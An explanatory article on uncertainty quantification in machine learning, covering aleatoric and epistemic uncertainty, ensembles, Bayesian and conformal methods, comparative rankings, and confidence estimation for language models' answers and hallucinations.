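# Using uncertainty estimates to find a model's weaknesses, explain them, and judge its forecasts of extreme events

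## What a model's uncertainty is and where it comes from

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a model's prediction may be from the truth. In machine learning, a model is a program that developers fit to past examples and then run on new cases. It takes an input, such as today's air pressure and humidity, and returns an output, such as a forecast of tomorrow's rain. Most models return an answer for any input, even when the answer is likely to be wrong, and the answer alone does not show how reliable it is. An uncertainty estimate adds a probability distribution, a range or a score to each answer, which helps users see which answers to check and developers see where the model needs work.

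A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible outcomes for one input. For example, a forecast for tomorrow might give a 60% chance of a dry day, 30% of light rain and 10% of heavy rain. "Dry" is the best single guess, but it leaves out the 10% chance of heavy rain, which matters most to a builder about to pour concrete.

For a quantity such as tomorrow's highest temperature, the distribution is a curve over all possible values, and a wider curve means greater uncertainty. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures that width well when the curve is Gaussian (symmetrical and bell-shaped), but less well when the curve is lopsided, with a long, thick tail on one side. For lopsided curves, *Taming Uncertainty in a Complex World* (Chen, Wiggins and Andreou, 2024) recommends Shannon entropy, the average over all outcomes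 of the negative logarithm of their probability. For a yes-or-no question, with logarithms to base 2, entropy ranges from 0 bits when one answer is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely.

### Training data, held-out data and distribution shift

A model's probabilities come from its training data, which pairs past inputs with the outcomes that followed. The training procedure searches a family of candidate models for one with a low average error on those pairs. Because the model was chosen for its low error on the training data, that error tends to understate its error on other data. Developers therefore measure the error on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training.

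A model can perform well on average on held-out data and still give bad individual answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case. They also show two test images that EfficientNet, an image classifier, mislabeled with high confidence, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

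Held-out data also come from the same source as the training data, but the data a model receives in use may not. This difference between training data and data in use is called distribution shift. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then deployed in a snowy Boston winter. Developers who foresee the snow can prepare for it fairly easily, but shifts that nobody foresaw are harder to handle. A model's stated probabilities may match observed frequencies in the laboratory but not on data of a different kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a coin. A statistician can use a run of tosses to estimate the coin's bias and put an interval around the estimate, but the interval is worthless if somebody may swap the coin.

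### Noise, ignorance and wrong assumptions

Two forecasts can be equally uncertain for different reasons. A fair coin lands heads half the time, and studying fair coins further will not improve the forecast. Someone who speaks no Swahili also has an even chance of guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find the answer in a dictionary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use these examples to introduce two terms that most of the field relies on. The coin toss illustrates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or noise and remains however much data of the same kind one collects. The Swahili question illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce.

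High aleatoric uncertainty points to a shortcoming in the data. The labels may be noisy, as when an instrument misreads or two doctors give the same scan different diagnoses, or the inputs may leave out something that helps to determine the outcome. In the second case, recording the missing variable can remove the noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when plotted by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends on the inputs recorded, the outcomes allowed and the family of models considered.

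In the simplest case, high epistemic uncertainty is a sign of too little data. Where training examples are sparse, many different models fit them equally well but make different predictions.

Misspecification is a harder case, in which a model's assumptions exclude the true relationship. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, more data will not correct the error, only estimate the wrong line more precisely. Standard methods handle this shortcoming worst. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that uncertainty about the choice of model family is very difficult to capture, let alone quantify, and that most analyses assume the family is right. They add that this problem nearly disappears for very flexible models such as neural networks, but later work has disputed this.

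### Splitting the total

To put numbers on the two kinds, researchers usually start from an ensemble, several models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Write $p_m$ for the predictive distribution of member $m$, $\bar p$ for the average over all $M$ members, and $H$ for entropy. Then

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \;+\; I .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the right side splits it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If we suppose that one member is correct, no doubt remains about which model to use, so any entropy left in its prediction must be aleatoric. Averaging that entropy over the members gives the aleatoric term, and the remainder, $I$, counts as epistemic. $I$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, which is the average number of bits that seeing the outcome would reveal about which member is right.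 It is zero when all members give the same distribution and grows as they disagree more.

Variance splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Var}_m(y) \;+\; \mathrm{Var}(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_m(y)$ is the variance that member $m$ predicts and $\mu_m$ is its mean. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the mean is just the probability $p_m$ of a yes, and the member's variance is $p_m(1-p_m)$.

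Two equally weighted ensemble members might both give a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, or one might give 95% and the other 5%.

| Chances of rain | Total entropy | Average entropy of members | Disagreement | Total variance | Average variance of members | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bit | 0.71 bit | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |

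The averaged forecast is 50% in both cases, but splitting the uncertainty distinguishes them. When both members give 50%, the split attributes all of the uncertainty to chance in the weather. When they give 95% and 5%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and more data should show which. In this second case, the two formulas give somewhat different values for the epistemic share, because disagreement makes up 71% of the entropy and 81% of the variance. Both formulas use only the members' outputs, so if both members gave 95% and both were wrong, the disagreement would be zero.

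### The dispute over the two-way split

The entropy version is still standard practice in deep learning, according to *probly* (2026), which also notes criticism of it. Keeping aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart is useful in practice because people can often refuse a decision, postpone it or gather more data, and they then need to know whether more data would help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that someone who must decide immediately may not care where the uncertainty comes from.

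*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), which Hüllermeier himself co-wrote, makes one of the sharper criticisms of the entropy formula. It considers a yes-or-no question about which nothing is known, so that every probability of a yes between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Epistemic uncertainty ought to be at its highest here, but the formula puts it at only about 0.28 bit. If data then rule out every probability except 0 and 1, much has been learned, yet the formula gives 1 bit, the maximum.

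Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same example to show that the field has no agreed meaning for the word "epistemic". Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models call it maximal in the two-point case. Those who define it by how many models remain plausible call it close to minimal. For a third group, who define it by how near the input lies to the training data, the answer depends on that distance. The disagreement measure is reasonable here as a measure of how much there is to gain from the next observation, since a single observation would settle whether the probability is 0 or 1. It does not measure how much the data have already ruled out.

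Using the variance split instead of mutual information does not remove the difficulty with complete ignorance. The variance between models is 1/12 when every probability is equally plausible, lower than the 1/4 in the two-point case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already listed this as a defect of variance when *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopted the split on the ground that it avoids the faults found in mutual information.

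Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" means. When a straight line is fitted to a curve, some authors call the leftover error aleatoric because no amount of data will shrink it as long as the model stays a straight line. Others reply that the error was never irreducible, because a curved model would shrink it. Kirchhof and colleagues note that a developer who treats the error as noise may never try the better model. The distinction is even less clear for chatbots. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has no single answer until someone names a country. That uncertainty is irreducible given only the words of the question, but becomes reducible once the chatbot can ask a follow-up question. Kirchhof and colleagues still accept that the two terms are useful, for instance in choosing which training examples to collect, but they ask authors to state exactly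 what they mean by them.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the data source, the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after infinite data, and the average entropy of the members' current predictions. These are equal only in special cases. The members' average entropy is at best an estimate of the entropy that would remain after infinite data. In very simple simulations, the resulting estimate of reducible uncertainty could be far off when there were few data, even though the models were certain to converge to the truth eventually.

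An alternative definition of uncertainty starts with the decision someone has to make and the loss from a wrong one. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, calculated using the model's own probabilities. This is the variance if the loss is squared error and the entropy if the loss is logarithmic. The reducible part is the amount by which new data are expected to lower this uncertainty, so it depends on which data one plans to collect.

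*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) extends this by deriving many of the rival measures from a single method, in which the choice of loss function determines the aleatoric and epistemic terms. By this account, the 71% and 81% in the rain example do not contradict each other, because they come from different loss functions. Alamri and colleagues also report that Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and attribute its problems to the mathematics available so far.

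This does much to settle the disagreement about definitions, but it doesn't answer the objection that the estimates leave something out. Alamri and colleagues' own method produces a third term besides aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, a bias that measures how far the averaged model is from the truth. In general, nobody can compute this bias without already knowing the truth.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that a model's systematic error can be mistaken for noise in the data. They generated data from a known curve that wiggles steeply on the left, where there is almost no noise, and runs smoothly on the right, where there is a lot. They then trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict both a mean and a noise level. Networks of this type are flexible enough in principle to follow the curve, but these missed it on the left because of regularisation, the routine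 practice of penalising complicated fits. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose there, as if the data were noisy, and its epistemic estimate stayed low. Those estimates would usually be taken to mean that more data or a better model could not help on the left, when in fact they could.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that epistemic estimates can be trusted locally if they are calibrated, which means roughly that the stated uncertainty matches what is observed. However, it averages bias over cases that receive the same prediction, whereas Jiménez and colleagues compare the model with the true probability at each input, so the reply addresses a narrower claim than theirs. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on wind power forecasting, adds a bias term to the variance formula but does not try to estimate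 it, and warns that a misspecified model can be unreliable without showing high uncertainty. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a reasonable guide to whether noise or thin data lies behind a doubtful prediction, but a poor guide to errors that all ensemble members share, which can only be found by comparing predictions with real outcomes.

### Interpretability and extreme events

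Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from an input to an output. A person can read a short decision tree directly, but to understand a large neural network, researchers apply a separate method afterwards, such as feature attribution, which divides an output among the input variables. *Artificial intelligence for modeling and understanding extreme weather and climate events* (Camps-Valls, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of such explanations as making the rationale of a black-box method understandable by humans. The explanation may cover the model's prediction or the uncertainty attached to it.

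An extreme event is a rare outcome in the tail of a distribution, where the largest or smallest values lie. Statisticians often use a fixed percentile as the cutoff and call the outermost 1% or 5% of values extreme. By the 5% rule, every weather station has about 18 extremely hot days in an average year, even if none of them harms anyone. Camps-Valls and colleagues argue that such definitions are often insufficient, because damage depends on place and society, on several variables acting together, and on effects that build up over time. Six dry weeks can ruin a harvest even if no single day is unusual. They note that percentile rules also miss events identified by experts and in records of damage.

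## Estimating the uncertainty of a predictive model

The formulas that split uncertainty start from predictive distributions, but many models output only a single answer. Researchers had neural networks in mind when they developed most of the methods for producing these distributions. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Some methods require a new loss function or several training runs, while others work on a network that has already been trained.

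### Models trained to output a distribution

A network that forecasts tomorrow's highest temperature can return two numbers instead of one, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for the input $x$. Together they define a Gaussian curve. Training then needs a loss that scores the whole curve, and the usual choice is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the curve is high at the value $y$ that occurred. Up to a constant, it is

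$$L = \log \sigma(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma(x)^2}.$$

The first term penalises a wide curve, and the second penalises a narrow curve centred far from the observed value. If the mean is off by 2 degrees, the loss is 2.00 for $\sigma = 1$, 1.19 for $\sigma = 2$ and 1.51 for $\sigma = 4$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error, so over many similar inputs $\sigma$ ends up close to the typical error.

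For a classifier, the same loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. Most classifiers are already trained with this loss, so they output probabilities with no extra computation. However, these probabilities have no option for "none of the above". Rudner and Toner give the example of a classifier for handwritten zip codes that is given an image of a bug squashed on the page. It must still divide 100% among the ten digits.

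Likelihood training can also fail when there is little training data. A flexible network may fit its training points almost exactly, and as its errors approach zero, shrinking $\sigma$ with them keeps lowering the loss. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, observed this in small networks trained on 30 to 500 examples. The predicted variance collapsed, and the 90% prediction intervals contained almost none of the test outcomes.

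The Gaussian curve is itself an assumption. Clare (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, a training course for the European weather centre ECMWF, counts the need to know the shape of the distribution as a drawback of this approach. Quantile training avoids it. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome stays below with probability $\tau$, and a network learns to output it, as $q$, by minimising

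$$\rho_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss is 0.9 for a guess one degree too low and 0.1 for a guess one degree too high. Raising $q$ slightly therefore reduces the average loss as long as more than 10% of outcomes lie above it, and the average loss is lowest where exactly 10% do. A network that outputs the 5% and 95% quantiles gives a 90% range, which can be lopsided if the data are.

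Both kinds of training take about as much compute as training an ordinary network, and both capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Where training data are sparse, the predicted spread is as unreliable as the predicted mean, and nothing makes the spread widen.

### Deep ensembles

Training several such networks adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced this method as an alternative to Bayesian methods, which then dominated research on uncertainty in deep learning. The developer trains $M$ networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their predictive distributions. Suppose five members forecast highs of 20, 21, 21, 22 and 26 degrees, each with a variance of 1. The combined mean is 22. The total variance is 5.4, with 1 from noise and 4.4 from disagreement between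 members, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.3 degrees. Most of the variance comes from the single forecast of 26.

Random starting weights are enough to make the members differ because training can end at many different sets of weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit this explanation to Fort and colleagues (2020). Separate training runs reach different regions of low loss, with regions of higher loss between them. The resulting networks fit the training data about equally well but can diverge on other inputs.

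An ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times the training, memory and computation of a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg say that five members is the common choice and that adding more helps little. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that even five is often too many for people who download a large pre-trained model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

Some ensembles save compute and memory by sharing most of the weights among their members. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix $W$, and member $m$ multiplies it entry by entry by the outer product of its own two short vectors, $W_m = W \odot (r_m s_m^{\top})$. Gillis and Trappenberg rate BatchEnsemble near the bottom, citing a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that its members behave almost identically. However, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) ranks it above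 full ensembles on every uncertainty measure for a shifted version of Adult, a table of census data. The loss from sharing weights evidently depends on the task.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The network then processes the same input many times, each time with different units switched off, and the outputs serve as an ensemble. Their spread estimates epistemic uncertainty. If each pass returns a distribution, the average spread of those distributions gives the aleatoric part, as before.

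Estimating uncertainty with dropout takes one training run and multiple passes per prediction. A network that already contains dropout layers needs no retraining. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used dropout as a baseline, with 20 passes and, for images, 20% of units switched off.

All the thinned networks come from one training run, so they stay in one valley of the loss landscape and their predictions tend to be too similar, especially far from the training data. How much the predictions differ also depends on the fraction of units switched off, which developers usually choose for other reasons. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes Monte Carlo dropout as widely used because it is simple, but now generally worse than ensembles and Laplace methods at matching stated confidence to observed accuracy.

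### Bayesian networks and the Laplace approximation

A Bayesian network treats the weights $w$ themselves as uncertain. It begins with a prior distribution over weights, uses Bayes' rule to update it with the training data $D$, and averages the predictions of all possible networks in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

When the data leave many different weights plausible, the averaged prediction is spread out. Averaging captures both kinds of uncertainty in principle, but nobody can compute the integral exactly for a modern network, and Rudner and Toner note that any approximation loses the guarantee of accuracy. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior and roughly doubles the number of trainable parameters. Sampling methods come closer to the true posterior but require much more computation.

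The Laplace approximation is the cheapest route because it starts from a network that has already finished training. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $w^*$, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around them. The method approximates the posterior by a Gaussian,

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1}).$$

If the second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is 100, the weight's standard deviation is 0.1, so the data determine it closely. If the second derivative is 4, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the weight could change considerably without harming the fit. For a network that predicts a number, uncertainty in the weights adds $g^{\top} H^{-1} g$ to the variance of a prediction, where $g$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives.

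A network with a million weights has a matrix $H$ with a trillion entries, so most users apply the method only to the last layer. This version requires the trained network, its training data and one extra calculation. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Daxberger and colleagues showed in 2021 that it could match deep ensembles on calibration. Gillis and Trappenberg object that it treats all the earlier layers as certain, although those layers determine the last layer's input, and they rate it low for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

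### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can do without a network altogether. The developer chooses a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that states how similar the outputs at two inputs should be, and the prediction for a new input follows from its similarity to each training input. Let $K$ hold the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, $k_x$ those between the new input and each training input, $\mathbf{y}$ the training outputs (shifted to have mean zero) and $s^2$ the noise variance. The mean and variance of the prediction are then

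$$\mu(x) = k_x^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}k_x ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The variance $v(x)$ is epistemic, and adding $s^2$ gives the total for a new observation.

Suppose there is a single training point, the noise variance is 0.1, and the kernel is the common $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. At the training point, $v$ is $1 - 1/1.1$, or about 0.09. It rises to 0.67 at distance 1, and at distance 3 it is practically 1, its value without any data. Uncertainty automatically grows with distance from the data, which none of the network methods described so far guarantees.

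Developers usually tune the kernel to the training outputs, but once they have fixed it, the variance $v(x)$ depends only on where the training inputs lie. If the kernel is badly chosen, the variance can be low between training inputs even where the prediction is wrong. The method is also slow on large datasets, because inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points. Doubling the data makes the inversion take eight times as long.

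SNGP replaces a neural network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that inputs that are far apart stay far apart inside the network. It needs one training run and one pass per prediction.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network predicts its own epistemic uncertainty in one forward pass. The version that Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018 classifies inputs into $K$ classes. It outputs $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, which define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If $\alpha_0$ is their sum, the predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, and $K/\alpha_0$ is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty.

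With three classes, the outputs (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class a probability of one third. The epistemic measure is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the network has no evidence about the first input, while the second input is truly ambiguous. An ordinary classifier would return the same probabilities for both.

Training labels record which class was correct but not how much evidence there was. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* notes that networks with different epistemic estimates can reach exactly the same training loss. The scale of the evidence then depends heavily on an extra penalty term that the developer picks. A related design, the prior network, also trains on examples of unfamiliar inputs so that it doesn't rely on that term alone, but it depends on those examples resembling the unfamiliar inputs it later receives.

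### Distance from the training data

Another approach directly measures how unusual an input is. The developer passes the training data through the trained network and records the outputs of one of its last layers, called features. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. For a new input, a low density under all of these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the predicted class probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty. An older method, DUQ, uses the distance to the nearest class centre instead of a density. Both methods need only one pass through the network and a small calculation for each prediction.

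These scores depend on the quality of the network's features. A network can give a strange image nearly the same features as familiar ones if the difference did not matter during training, so DDU and DUQ constrain training to keep different inputs apart. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that such constraints do little for calibration or for detecting unfamiliar inputs, though the paper promotes a rival approach based on sets of probabilities. A distance score also has no natural unit. It can rank inputs by how familiar they are, but an unusual input may still be easy to classify, and the model may always get a familiar one wrong.

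### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction ignores the inside of the model and works from its past errors. For a model that predicts a number, the simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Take $n$ held-out cases with known outcomes.
2. Run the model on them, record the size of each error, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of misses to accept, compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ (rounding up), and call the $k$-th smallest error $q$.
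4. For each new input, report the prediction plus or minus $q$.

Suppose a temperature model has errors of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7 and 4.1 degrees on nine held-out days. For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $k$ is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so $q$ is the eighth error, 2.7. A forecast of 18 degrees becomes a range from 15.3 to 20.7. For a 90% range, $k$ is 9 and the half-width grows to 4.1. For 95%, $10 \times 0.95$ rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the range is infinitely wide. A finite range requires at least 19 held-out cases for 95% and at least 99 for 99%, which is a serious obstacle for extreme events.

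The guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new case would be just as probable in any other order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It has probability 8/10 of falling in the first eight places, where it is no larger than 2.7. This holds even if the model is poor or the errors don't follow a Gaussian curve, although a poor model will have wide ranges.

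The 80% coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out days and over inputs. With nine held-out days, the true coverage of the resulting ranges varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a thousand days. Coverage can also differ between kinds of input. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 days are calm and 100 are stormy. Ranges that contain the outcome on 873 calm days and 27 stormy days have 90% coverage overall, but they miss the outcome on 73 of the 100 stormy days.

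A constant half-width makes this problem worse. *GeoQ* (2026), which estimates the errors of fast substitutes for physical simulations, uses split conformal prediction as a baseline and describes its output as a fixed bound that does not depend on the input. Conformalized quantile regression (Romano et al., 2019) lets the width vary. The model predicts a lower and an upper quantile, and the error is the distance from the outcome to the nearer quantile, counted as negative if the outcome falls between them. The method then moves both ends of every range outward by $q$, or inward if $q$ is negative. For a classifier, the error can be one minus the probability given to the correct class, and the output is the set of all classes for which one minus the predicted probability is at most $q$.

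The held-out errors used in conformal prediction reflect every source of error, including any systematic error from misspecification that an ensemble would miss, so on average the ranges are wide enough to cover it. But the method does not separate these sources, and with a constant half-width, the range is no wider for an unfamiliar input. Manchingal and colleagues are therefore only partly right that conformal prediction basically models aleatoric uncertainty.

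Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. Rudner and Toner add that users often cannot tell when this has happened, and that the assumption tends to fail in the applications where people most want uncertainty estimates. A later variant by Gibbs and Candès, adaptive conformal inference, handles data that arrive over time by widening its ranges after misses and narrowing them after hits. In tests by Zhan and colleagues that involved no deliberate shift, conformal ranges contained close to the intended share of outcomes on two datasets but fell well short on two others. This may be because every run used the same test set, whereas the guarantee also averages over test cases.

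### How the methods rank now

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, based mainly on benchmarks from 2019 and 2020. They also report that the lead of deep ensembles over other methods narrows when all methods get the same calibration adjustment. In newer comparisons, the ranking of methods depends on what the uncertainty estimates are used for.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. They treated the distribution of human labels as the true probabilities, so they could compute the regret for each image, which is how much worse the classifier's prediction was than the best possible one. The table gives each method's rank out of fourteen on three tasks that use its epistemic estimate: recognising images from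 another dataset, choosing which images to label next, and sorting the test images by regret. SWAG, one of the methods, fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training.

| Method | Recognising unfamiliar images | Choosing images to label | Ordering images by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| BatchEnsemble | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4 | 8 | 7 |
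| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (10%) | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 3 |

Deep ensembles rank first in two columns and in the middle of the third. SNGP ranks near the bottom at recognising unfamiliar images, although its designers made it sensitive to distance for that purpose. The evidential network ranks first in the regret column, which depends only on the order of the images, but last of all fourteen when the size of the regret counts as well. That may be why *probly*, which measured accuracy on the images left after discarding the most uncertain ones, found evidential methods consistently worse than its baseline, although it used a different dataset. The evidential network also drops from first to thirteenth in the regret column when squared error on the probabilities replaces the logarithmic loss.

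The ranking of methods changes again when the task is to predict numbers from little data. Zhan and colleagues trained six methods on five datasets, drawing fifty random training sets of each size, and compared them by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which favors predictive distributions that are narrow and close to the outcome. Monte Carlo dropout, supposedly the weaker method, beat deep ensembles at every training size on a dataset of robot-arm movements. Deep ensembles were better on a dataset about yachts. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. SWAG did well on CIFAR-10H, but with 30 examples its average score was about six times worse than a deep ensemble's, even after Zhan and colleagues excluded the runs that failed to converge.

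We can infer little about large networks from these small ones, and CIFAR-10H is a single set of small photographs. Still, the reversals are large enough that a published ranking is weak evidence of which method will work best on a new problem. A developer with held-out data should use it to compare two or three methods.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends most on access to the model. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can use split conformal prediction, given a few hundred cases with known outcomes. Clare also suggests running the model on slightly altered copies of the input, which shows how sensitive the output is to input errors but does not reveal gaps in the model's training. Someone who has the weights and training data, but no budget for retraining, can also use the last-layer Laplace approximation, feature density and, if the network contains dropout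 layers, Monte Carlo dropout.

A developer who is already planning to train a network should have it output a distribution or quantiles, because this takes almost no extra computation and supplies the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, which other methods build on. If three to five training runs are feasible, a deep ensemble of such networks is the best default, particularly for recognising unfamiliar inputs or deciding which data to collect next. When every prediction has to be fast, DDU recognises unfamiliar inputs almost as well in a single pass, but it ranked poorly at choosing images to label, so it is a bad choice for guiding data collection. For a few hundred or a few thousand measurements of a smoothly varying quantity, a Gaussian process is practical and needs no network.

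If users need a range with a stated chance of containing the truth, conformal prediction should be the last step, whichever method produced the estimate. With an ensemble, one can divide each held-out error by the ensemble's standard deviation for that input, rank the results, and multiply the chosen quantile by the standard deviation for each new input. The ranges are then wider where the members disagree, and they still contain the truth at the stated rate on average, as long as the new cases resemble the held-out ones.

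## Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its answers and internal states

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. At each step the model acts as a classifier, giving a probability to every token it could write next. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses among 50,257 tokens. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty therefore apply to each step, but a user wants to know whether the finished answer is true.

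Language models often produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

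$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x).$$

Long answers get low probabilities regardless of their content. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has probability 0.59 and an answer of 20 tokens has probability 0.12. A common correction is to average the log-probabilities of the tokens, which gives both answers the same score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

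Averaging log-probabilities across tokens can also hide uncertainty about a token that determines whether the answer is correct. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a language model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose such an answer has 20 tokens and the model is certain of all but the last letter, which has probability 0.5. The average log-probability then corresponds to a probability of 0.97 per token, although the answer has an even chance of being wrong.

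The opposite problem arises when one meaning has many wordings. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives 50% probability to "Paris", 30% to "It's Paris" and 20% to "The capital of France is Paris". The entropy over these answers is 1.49 bits, about the same as for a random guess among three options, even though all the probability is on the same city. Token probabilities combine uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording, and only the first is relevant to whether the answer is true.

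Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on such questions. GPT-4's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Their calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they prefer. A finished chatbot's token probabilities can therefore be poorly calibrated even when wording plays no part.

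Some companies do not release token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes running the finished answer through a second, open model and using that model's probabilities instead. But this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text. If the two models learned different facts or write in different styles, the score can be too high or too low.

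### Asking the model for its confidence

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right. In the P(True) method, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model generates several answers to a question. In a second prompt, the user lists these answers and asks whether the most probable one is (a) true or (b) false. The probability of the token "a" is the confidence score. The prompt usually begins with up to 20 worked examples, so the user needs some questions with known answers.

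Yes-or-no questions work less well, at least on small models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, whether it was sure it knew a particular film, song, city or basketball player. It leaned towards "yes" even when it had got every tested fact about the item wrong.

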